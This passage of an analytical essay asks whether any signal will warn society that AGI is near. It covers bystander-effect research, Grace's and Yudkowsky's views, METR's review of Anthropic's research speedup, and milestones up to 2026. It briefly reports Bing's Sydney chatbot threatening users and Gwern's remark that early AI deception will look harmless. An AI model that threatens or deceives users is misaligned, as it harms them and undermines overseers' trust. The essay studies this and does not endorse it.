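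Inside information can also mislead. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of the gains came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason step by step, which does not lower the loss. An OpenAI employee who watched only the loss in late 2025 would have thought progress had almost stopped, while anyone could see METR's published time horizons doubling.

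Then loss began to fall quickly, and outsiders could not see it. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the record as long-awaited evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving.

But a falling loss does not give a date for AGI. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People who extrapolate time horizons have the same problem. OpenAI's expectation for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is at least a prediction, though "transformative" is vague enough that people may disagree about whether it came true.

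### Whether outsiders could have known

Many people moved their timelines earlier after METR's report, and Lifland and colleagues called it the biggest single reason for their own change. Mowshowitz thought they were late, since people with inside information, he wrote, had already been "shouting from the rooftops" that timelines were short. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asked whether anyone had really needed "three people from METR" to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about themselves.

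He can point to a fair amount of public evidence. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. It also said, according to Tom's Hardware, that its model Claude completed 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published an estimate that its progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5.

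Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which doesn't show that AI was speeding up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that eightfold growth in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's public risk report in August was also less informative than the private version. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Readers of the public report could not tell whether the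 speedup was close to two or well below it.

Some people who followed the subject for a living were also surprised. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He thinks they should have known better, which is partly fair, since the estimate of 1.5 was already in print. But they still learned something when METR confirmed the same number, because much of what METR added was a reason to believe Anthropic.

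METR's published account gave readers limited evidence, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on something it couldn't show, but readers who don't trust Anthropic have to rely on METR's judgment of the redacted evidence.

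The argument that outsiders lacked decisive facts is stronger in the case of OpenAI's loss. Outsiders could see that the company's models were improving, but not how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

### Reasons to doubt insiders

Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and came days after the company filed to go public. Investors like to hear that a company's AI is speeding up its research. But Anthropic also has a reason to understate the speedup, because its safety policy sets thresholds for it, and the company may have to take further precautions if it admits crossing one.

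METR and Anthropic have disagreed about whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in the fall that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

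METR has incentives of its own. It acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticized redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Employees' reports of their own productivity are the weakest evidence from inside the laboratories. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing, and because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, based on other evidence.

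Better data would not remove all the disagreement. METR's team was not unanimous about the speedup, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of it came from AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Insiders evidently learned about the faster pace some months before the public did. That is a much smaller advantage than knowing when AGI will arrive, which also depends on how long the acceleration lasts and how much more progress AGI requires.

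### What outsiders could check

Sarma and colleagues think the leading laboratories are best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research, and that outsiders who try to infer it from indirect signs will do far worse. They also expect each company to be reluctant to publish such measurements alone, because doing so could help competitors or attract regulation. They therefore suggest that companies agree on common formats.

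Companies could start by publishing, a few months late, the test scores of their internal models and the dates when employees first got access. Outsiders could then redo METR's calculation without learning how Anthropic trained its models. Figures for the computation used in experiments would help settle the dispute between Tadepalli and METR, though a company might consider those figures more sensitive. To measure productivity, a company could randomly assign some tasks to be done without AI and compare the times, which would be more convincing than asking people how much faster they feel.

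Loss would be easier to compare between companies if they measured it per character instead of per token, on text that an outside organisation had written and kept secret. Mowshowitz thinks these comparisons can wait, because at first it is most useful to know how loss changes from one of a company's models to the next.

McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a reason to delay publication or show some evidence only to officials. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report.

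None of these measurements would show how far ahead insiders can see. To learn that, outsiders need forecasts that insiders made before they knew the results. Anthropic already makes such forecasts, and it let METR see those for a future model. A company could leave its forecasts with an evaluator, who would publish them beside the actual results once the model was finished. After a few models, outsiders would know whether insiders' six-month forecasts had been right, and whether they had been more accurate than an outsider's extension of the existing trend.

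## Why groups ignore signs of danger, and what alarms do

Even if laboratories published everything that METR saw at Anthropic, people would still have to decide whether to act on it, and they would watch each other while deciding. Yudkowsky's social claim is that no sign short of AGI will make people comfortable acting. His main evidence is a 1968 psychology experiment.

### Smoke through a vent

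Bibb Latané and John Darley described the experiment in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They invited male Columbia students to discuss life at an urban university, and asked them to fill out a questionnaire in a waiting room first. Once the students had finished two pages, the experimenters began sending white smoke into the room through a small wall vent. They watched through a one-way mirror, and ended the trial if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of noticing it. By then the smoke made it hard to see.

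| Who was in the room | Trials | Trials in which a student reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 75% |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |

If students in groups of three had behaved as they did alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in over 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in three of the eight groups, which is the rate you would expect if each student independently had about a 15% chance of doing so.

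Eight groups is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the result. Even if only half of all students would report the smoke when alone, five or more of the eight groups would stay silent by chance in only about one in 800 such experiments.

People were also slower to notice the smoke when others were in the room. Students who were alone typically noticed it within five seconds, while the first person in a group took about 20. Latané and Darley thought that people among strangers keep their eyes on their own work to avoid staring.

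### Calm faces

Afterward, students who had stayed told the experimenters that they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapor from the air conditioning. Several thought the experimenters had added smog to imitate a city. Two students, from different groups, suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly, and neither seemed bothered by this. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

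Latané and Darley concluded that the others had changed what each student thought was happening. Someone who notices an ambiguous sign checks how others are reacting, and tries to seem calm while making up his mind. The others are doing the same, so everyone sees calm faces and decides that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Other people's calm is often useful evidence. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that the smoke means fire, and that someone who had judged the smoke independently would look calm 90% of the time if it were harmless and 30% of the time if it were a fire. Seeing two such people look calm should lower your estimate to under 3%. But if they look calm only because they are waiting to see what you do, their calm is not evidence, and your estimate should stay at 20%.

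A student afraid of looking foolish would stay despite thinking there may be a fire, whereas students in Latané and Darley's account stay because they have stopped thinking so. Yudkowsky uses the term pluralistic ignorance, but he combines the two explanations. He says people try not to look panicky, and later that they are reluctant to act because they are reluctant "to be seen looking foolish". People who have convinced themselves there is no danger need better evidence or an honest account of what the others think, while people who are embarrassed need an excuse to leave.

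The interviews support Latané and Darley's explanation only weakly, because the students also denied that the others had influenced them, which was plainly false.

Neither explanation covers another experiment that Darley and Latané published the same year. Participants sat in separate rooms, talked over an intercom, and heard one of the others apparently having a seizure. Everyone who thought they were the only listener helped, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could hear it too. The participants couldn't see each other, so they couldn't copy other people's calm expressions or worry much about their own. Darley and Latané proposed that each felt less responsible because someone else might already be helping. This probably happens to some extent with AGI too, since a worried minister can assume that another ministry is handling it.

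### Later experiments and street cameras

The bystander effect is people's tendency to help less when others are present. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by a modest 0.35 standard deviations. By the usual conversion, if half of people would help when alone, about 35% would help with others present. The drop from 75% to 10% in the smoke experiment, which Yudkowsky uses as his example, is about five times as large on the same scale.

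The effect was smaller when people saw the situation as dangerous, when the bystanders knew each other, and when the others present were real participants instead of actors pretending to be calm. The British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, described an experiment by Fischer and others in which a man became violent toward a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those with a companion did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues think people recognize a serious emergency faster and with less doubt, so others influence them less.

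*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further, claiming that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. In their own summary, Fischer and colleagues say more cautiously that the effect shrinks in dangerous situations and disappears in some.

In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9% of them. Each additional bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10%.

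Philpot and colleagues say that they did not test the bystander effect, although people sometimes take these results as a refutation of it. They measured whether anyone helped, while the bystander effect concerns what each person does. On average, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so roughly three-quarters did nothing. If each of 16 people had only a 15% chance of acting, the rate that fits the smoke groups, somebody would still act 92% of the time. The two findings are compatible because a large crowd can be fairly safe even if most of its members are passive.

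The footage came from entertainment districts, where many bystanders had probably been drinking, and Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming gesture as help. But the recordings had no sound, so the count missed anyone who only shouted. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review, concludes from such studies that getting bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies.

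That conclusion may not apply to AGI, because a street fight is easy to recognize, and everyone can see that the others see it too. The 1968 result still holds in a narrower form, which is that people are slower to act in company mainly when they can't tell whether anything is wrong. A graph of AI test scores is ambiguous in this way, as was the white vapor from the vent. But the students were strangers in groups of three with six minutes to decide, while people have had years to discuss AGI, often with friends, and a society is far larger.

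### Weaker evidence than smoke

Yudkowsky's argument from the smoke experiment to AGI depends on comparing smoke with alarms. If people ignored smoke because they thought a fire was too unlikely to be worth the trouble, they should be even more reluctant to leave for an alarm, which is weaker evidence of fire. He says they leave readily for alarms, and concludes that they ignored the smoke because they worried about what others would think.

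He applies the same reasoning to AGI with a test, which is to imagine that everyone shares your estimate and approves of acting on it. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within fifteen years and says this is too uncertain to justify changing her work. If she would change it without hesitating in the imagined world, uncertainty can't be what stopped her, because it is the same in both worlds.

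The reasoning is sound so far, but the researcher may not have been afraid of looking foolish either. She would face no ridicule in the imagined world, but she would also have everybody's support, which would be some evidence that the plan is good. The head of an AI company could have the same change of heart without being embarrassed at all. She might refuse to slow down alone because rivals would overtake her, but gladly slow down if they all did.

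A second thought experiment can separate these motives. The researcher can imagine acting alone and in secret, for example by anonymously giving $5,000 to a safety project. If she would do that but wouldn't give the money under her own name, embarrassment is probably stopping her. If she would act only when others did, she has a coordination problem. A public signal might solve that too, but only if it led the others to act.

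### Alarms that people ignore

Grace wrote her 2021 reply partly because she doubted that real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. She tentatively accepts that people hide their fear from each other, but doubts that an alarm stops them from hiding it.

Part of Grace's evidence is a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm added. A person alone got up to investigate, while people sitting with actors stayed where they were. The professor in charge told her that the participants were real, but that his team had never written up the results. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm mostly waited for someone to tell them what to do, growing more nervous as they waited. They moved quickly once a person in a safety vest told them to leave.

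Grace also discusses a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. An evacuation expert said diners who could see the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish the meals they had paid for. She is unsure how well the evidence supports this account. Her collection of tweets from people ignoring alarms is even weaker evidence, since some of those alarms may have been drills.

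A controlled experiment supports her. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, tested how 150 people responded to a fire alarm, half in a real room and half in virtual reality. Some were alone, some had a companion who ignored the alarm, and some had a companion who responded to it. Compared with people who were alone, participants were less likely to leave if their companion ignored the alarm and more likely to leave if their companion responded. The companion's behavior influenced them even though both people could hear the alarm and knew that the other could too.

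People sometimes sit through fire alarms, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's comparison because it assumes that they leave readily. It also makes common knowledge harder to get. If you know that this happens, then when you hear an alarm you can't be sure that the others think it's time to leave, and they can't be sure about you. You all know that the alarm is ringing, but not that leaving is acceptable, which is what matters on Yudkowsky's account.

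### How alarms get people out

When alarms do work, Grace thinks they mostly tell people something they didn't know. They wake people who are asleep and alert people in other parts of the building. When she searched for stories of alarms that had saved lives, she found stories of this kind, and none about a group that had been watching the smoke until an alarm freed it from embarrassment. (She admits that nobody would be keen to tell that story.)

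In schools and dormitories, people also leave because someone in charge has made a rule that they must, and staying would mean an argument with the staff. A dean who wrote such a rule did so months earlier, when there was no smoke, so nobody could take it as a sign that he was frightened. Grace concludes that people can write cautious rules more easily from a distance, before there is anything to fear.

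Individuals can do something similar by committing in advance. Someone might say that he isn't worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm rings. He can say this without looking scared, and if the alarm rings, he has already given his reason for leaving. The siren also makes staying unpleasant, which gives even the calmest person an excuse to go.

Alarms also provide impersonal evidence. If Grace gets up because she smells smoke, her housemates may doubt her sense of smell, but if an alarm goes off, she can point to something that doesn't depend on her judgment. Even weak evidence can help in this way if other people can check it. In 2021 she thought a worried person could make a better case by pointing to what the language model GPT-3 could do than by saying that AI seemed scary.

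Most of these mechanisms can work partially. A piece of evidence can make it slightly easier for five people to speak, whereas common knowledge in Yudkowsky's sense seems to arrive all at once. People also created most of these mechanisms. They decided how much smoke should set off a fire alarm and that the siren means "go outside", and schools drilled children to obey it. Grace therefore thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to look for an alarm among AI's achievements. If people want one for AGI, they can agree in advance on a measurement and a response, as they did for fires.

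### Fear, or standing out

Grace also questions whether the wish not to look frightened has much to do with why people in groups ignore danger. She finds it about as hard to wear a cape in public, correct a professor's equation in front of a class, or suggest a better restaurant when a group is already walking to another as she does to react to a possible danger in front of others. She expects she would even find it hard to leave a quiet room to collect hundred-dollar bills falling outside the window. All of these would make her stand out without making her look frightened.

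People may stay because leaving a group amounts to asking the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. This explanation and the fear of looking scared predict different things if the student in the smoky room says, "I'm going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." Saying so should make leaving harder if he is ashamed of being afraid, but easier if he is worried about seeming to lead, because he is no longer asking anyone to come. Grace suspects it would be easier, but nobody seems to have tested this.

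If she is right, the bias is against whatever is unusual in a particular group, and only sometimes against caution. Once enough people share a worry, a member may find it embarrassing not to express it. She thinks this has happened with climate change, where people's politics largely determine which opinion is awkward to express.

She also asks whether the students in groups were wrong, since the smoke was harmless and those who stayed weren't hurt. Perhaps people alone are too jumpy and company steadies them. But that doesn't excuse the students, because they didn't know the smoke was harmless and checking would have taken only a short walk.

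### Worry that grew without an alarm

The students in Yudkowsky's example sit in silence, but in Grace's experience people usually talk about a possible fire. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each remark makes the next one less awkward. She thinks societies respond to dangers similarly.

In 1974 two chemists argued that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Grace thinks the nearest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supporting them, but the academy was investigating because people were already worried. Several countries then restricted the gases. Grace leaves out a better candidate, the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, which British scientists published in May 1985. Governments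 had signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer two months earlier, but they didn't agree to binding cuts until 1987.

In the early 1970s a few biologists began to worry about recombinant DNA experiments, which joined DNA from different species. In July 1974 some leading researchers publicly asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on rules for resuming them. No accident had happened, and some scientists objected until the end. This is Grace's best case, because the people with the power to stop did so on ambiguous evidence.

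People have called many things an alarm for climate change, including fires in California and Greta Thunberg's speeches, but no single event made everyone worry. Concern became widespread anyway, but it hasn't been enough to solve the problem. The world's annual carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992.

She adds that people never came close to agreeing about Covid-19, and that even Hiroshima was not a clear signal to act. Japan had still not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

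These cases show that people can become concerned without an alarm, but they don't show how often this happens in time. Grace lists dangers that people came to worry about, while dangers that everyone ignored until it was too late are harder to remember. Covid-19 and climate change also suggest that a society can discuss a danger at length and still respond badly.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a simple model to show that whether concern spreads can depend on small differences between people. Suppose ten officials in a department are all worried about AGI, and each will say so once enough colleagues have. The first needs nobody to speak before him, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first official speaks, then the second, and eventually all ten. Now suppose the second official needs two people to speak first instead of one. The first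 speaks, nobody follows, and the department looks calm, although its members are almost exactly as worried as in the first case.

In this model, modest evidence can be enough to get the officials to speak if it persuades the right person, so they don't need an alarm that reaches everyone at once. But an outsider can't tell from their silence whether it would take one person speaking up to prompt the rest, or nine.

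### What is left of the social claim

Grace gives good reasons to reject the idea that people can't act together until an event makes it respectable for everyone at once. Molecular biologists acted together without one. Kinateder and Warren found that a single companion who responds can make others more likely to leave, so the first people to speak about a danger may have some of the same effect as an alarm. Grace also undermines Yudkowsky's use of fire alarms as a model, since real alarms often fail to overcome the influence of a calm companion, and when they succeed, it's often for reasons other than the one he gives.

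Her reply barely challenges his prediction that no sign short of AGI itself would bring agreement that AGI is near. She says she is agnostic about this, and her historical cases mostly support him, because agreement was incomplete in those too. She also accepts that people will tend to respond later than they should.

They disagree most about whether partial agreement is enough, which depends on how much time there is. The ozone treaty came thirteen years after the chemists' warning, while the biologists agreed on rules seven months after their public appeal. Either pace might be fast enough if AGI is thirty years away, but only the biologists' would be if it is two years away. The biologists, however, were a small profession whose members mostly knew one another and depended on the same few funders. Grace writes in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people, and suspects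 that by the time society agrees to act, it will be too late.

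## Whether any AI achievement has been accepted as a sign that AGI is near

After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a New York Times writer said that a computer defeating a human champion at Go would show that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, guessed that this might take a hundred years, but AlphaGo won nineteen years later. In a 2016 article that Deccan Herald reprinted, the same writer decided that the earlier claim about Go "doesn't seem so true anymore".

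The writer had some good reasons. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, pointed out in the article that AlphaGo needed millions of examples to learn its patterns and couldn't apply them even to a similar game with different rules. But the writer's 1997 standard required only a victory, not that the program learn from few examples or adapt to new rules.

### Why early successes are weak evidence

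Yudkowsky explained this pattern by arguing that nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires or how easy it is to cheat at. The first impressive tasks that AI accomplishes will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. If a program did something remarkable in 1974, the task probably had an easy shortcut, because AI in 1974 wasn't very good.

Suppose experts list ten tasks that they think require general intelligence, and each has an independent 20% chance of having a shortcut that a narrow program could use. There is then an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that at least one task has a shortcut and could be solved without any progress towards AGI. A single success is therefore almost no evidence that AGI is closer. But the chance that six or more tasks have shortcuts is less than 1%, so six successes would be much stronger evidence.

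A skeptic can still reply that the experts were much worse at judging tasks than the 20% figure implies, as experts were with the Winograd schemas. This reply is less convincing when one program does several of the tasks, because a shortcut for chess doesn't help with translation.

Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue had mostly shown that a computer could play chess without techniques that work on other problems. AlphaGo impressed him more because its methods looked fairly general, and because he would have expected the human brain's general learning ability to be hard to match at Go. Two months after his essay, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been right about the method, though Mitchell was right about the trained program, since AlphaZero used a separate network for each game.

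He added that someone who had watched a thousand Earths might know whether a computer Go champion reliably appears ten years before AGI. On our Earth, AGI had not arrived by March 2026, ten years after a computer Go champion appeared.

### The alarm of April 2022

Language models were harder to explain away, because one model could translate, program and answer exam questions. *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) appeared in April 2022, the week Google announced its large language model PaLM. EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety work. The post, which was later marked as retracted, gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It suggested that the person who in practice pulls the movement's fire alarm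 might be Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

On 10 April the author called the post "rash and ill-conceived" and withdrew its call for an alarm, but not its estimate. They no longer thought an alarm would produce the careful, coordinated effort the situation needed.

Many of the replies were about what would happen after the alarm. One person who spent time with the movement's leaders feared that they would use up their influence and nothing real would happen, because the post had no plan. Another expected governments to react with hasty, badly aimed bans. Someone also asked whether the week's papers had come out together only because of a conference deadline. As Grace had argued the year before, an alarm can be useless even to people who share an estimate if they haven't agreed on how to respond.

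The author's estimate may yet look good, since three to seven years from April 2022 means between April 2025 and April 2029.

One of the people who replied described coming to expect AGI decades sooner, though no single achievement had persuaded them that it was near. About fifteen years earlier, they had expected AGI to take 60 to 90 years. They cut this to 40 to 60 years after AlphaGo, and to 15 to 30 after GPT-2. By April 2022, after further results from larger models, they gave an 80% chance that it would arrive in 2 to 15 years.

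### ChatGPT and Sydney

Etzioni had named conversation as one of his canaries, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could converse. It probably changed more minds than any other achievement in this period. Over the following year, the surveyed researchers' median date for AGI moved 13 years earlier, but it was still more than twenty years away.

Three months later Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern used the case to argue that people infer warning shots rather than observe them. One person sees a warning shot where another sees a minor bug that Microsoft can easily patch. The facts allow both readings because a warning shot, by definition, comes before anything terrible has happened.

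Gwern adds that early attempts at deception or threats will look incompetent, even adorable, like a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. People laughed at Sydney, set its lines to music and got used to it. Similarly, investigators of industrial accidents often find that there were many earlier near misses, and that each time people took the lack of harm as a sign that the danger was overblown.

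Gwern concludes that there will be no warning shots, because people who say they are waiting for one are only promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. This fairly describes people who never say what the event would look like. But a person can avoid this circularity by saying beforehand what event they are waiting for and how much it would change their mind.

### Gold at the olympiad

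In February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16% (*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano, 2022). Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and that he would raise his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%.

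His first revision, from 25% to 40%, means the medal would only double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Going from 25% to 90% would multiply the odds by 27, which would take almost five independent pieces of evidence of the same strength. Even someone who says in advance that he would take a sign seriously may need several more before he thinks the event is near.

Other people had expected more from an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, whether an AI that could win gold wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson thought the win would be one more benchmark. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* treated beating humans at mathematics as close to the last hurdle. Michael Vassar, the other party to that bet, asked how winning such bets could lead to "people actually updating".

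AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. There was little other reaction. Patel had published an essay in June called "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", and in October he released an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, under the title "AGI is still a decade away". Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their median dates for AGI later, for reasons unrelated to the olympiad.

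Sanderson explained in a second interview, *Grant Sanderson* (Patel, 2026), why the medal had meant less than Patel expected. Students can train for most olympiad problems, and by 2024 an AI could solve a geometry problem in nineteen seconds by brute force. Sanderson says the AI would have won gold that year if the contest had included one more geometry problem and one fewer in combinatorics, where the puzzles are more playful.

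The gold medal also followed visible progress. In April 2024, a commenter wrote under Christiano's post that Yudkowsky seemed on track to win, and that July a program reached the silver standard. By the time a program reached gold, people who followed the subject largely expected it. Gradual progress of this kind may add up to strong evidence even if no single step surprises people much.

### Puzzles designed to resist shortcuts

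In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, that he designed to prevent shortcuts. Each problem is a puzzle made of colored grids, with a new rule that people can usually work out from a few examples. Because the rules are new, a program should gain little from memorizing old puzzles.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI benchmark, and 87.5% with much more computation. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called this an important advance, but he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. His foundation released new versions of the benchmark in 2025 and 2026, and models have since scored highly on those too.

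Chollet has said we will know that AGI is here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That is a sensible way to recognize AGI, but it can't serve as a fire alarm, because AGI would have arrived by the time anyone could confirm that no such tasks remain.

### The proofs of 2026

In the same 2026 interview, Patel asked whether an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem might still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. He admitted that he was "totally moving the goalpost". A few years earlier, he had asked why AI systems with so much knowledge never connected ideas from different fields to make a discovery, and by 2026 they were doing so in mathematics.

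Sanderson thought an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis might indicate wider ability, depending on how the proof worked. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function connected to the prime numbers. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery once showed a formula about these zeros to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognized it from the study of atomic nuclei. An AI expert in two existing fields would be well suited to finding a proof through a link of that kind, but the proof would be little evidence that the AI could do office work. Sanderson would be more surprised if an AI could build a new body of theory to prove the hypothesis and that ability had no effect on the rest of the economy.

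OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium problem in September. It relied heavily on an existing strategy, so by Sanderson's test it was the less alarming kind.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he wrote that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly a couple of months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

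Patel was impressed by how quickly AI had improved. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was automating proof, and that there was very little evidence it could ask powerful questions or discover new fields. Patel replied that it had solved a Millennium Prize problem *without* being able to do those things.

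He also thinks their absence matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want theories more than long lists of settled conjectures, but an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, even if nobody understands why. An AI that tries many known ideas in new combinations could therefore be more useful to the company than to a mathematics department.

The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computing power, while a company may need weeks and many chips to find out whether a training method works at full scale. Even if AI were equally inventive in both fields, it could progress more slowly in AI research.

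Besides mathematics, Patel cited METR's report on Anthropic and figures from AI companies. Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest tenth of users among researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August.

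### What the essay predicted

In 2017, laboratory heads gave three reasons for thinking AGI was distant. Their reasons implied that they would think it was near if they saw how to build it with their current tools, no longer found their own work difficult, or were impressed by an AI in conversation. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that could impress them in conversation would already be an AGI.

ChatGPT met this criterion in 2022, when it could hold an impressive conversation. That was at least four years before AGI, a longer warning than Yudkowsky had thought possible. A reader later asked under the essay whether ChatGPT was therefore an AGI or whether their own perception was mistaken. But ChatGPT didn't convince skeptical scientists that AGI was close. Most of them found other things that AI couldn't do, as Yudkowsky had expected them to do with every sign.

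The criterion about difficult work is partly met. Anthropic's employees now try experiments they would once have skipped as too much trouble, although they presumably still spend their days on whatever remains hard. Some leading researchers also think they can see a route to AGI through having AI do the research that people can't, although that isn't the same as knowing how to build AGI themselves.

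Yudkowsky's forecast about laboratory heads has been less accurate. He expected that even when AGI lacked only its last piece, prestigious heads of AI research groups would still be writing articles mocking the fear of extinction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some prominent researchers still dismiss the danger, but most leaders of the companies closest to AGI say it is real while continuing to build the technology, a combination the essay didn't anticipate.

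Another scenario, which he called implausibly specific, came closer to what happened. He imagined a sudden flood of papers in which AI solved fundamental problems at an increasing pace, until even people who considered themselves sober said AGI might be only fifteen years away. In November 2026, after a year of such papers, one of the best-known skeptics of short timelines gave a median estimate of 2040 for AGI, fourteen years away.

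The forecast that disagreement will last until the end can't be settled before the end. It has held so far.

### Autumn 2026

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving superintelligence was "gambling with our lives". According to Chivers's *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, said Anthropic was racing to build it first because the company believed it was the only responsible laboratory. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts.

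Researchers had left AI companies with warnings before, but the response from inside Anthropic was more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

On 28 September a group of researchers and policy leaders published a white paper on AI that automates its own development. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) summarizes their argument that once AI can do research and development as well as experts can, one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and a year's worth of advances might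 take weeks. The group asks for mandatory reporting of incidents, independent evaluators and ways to pause some of the work.

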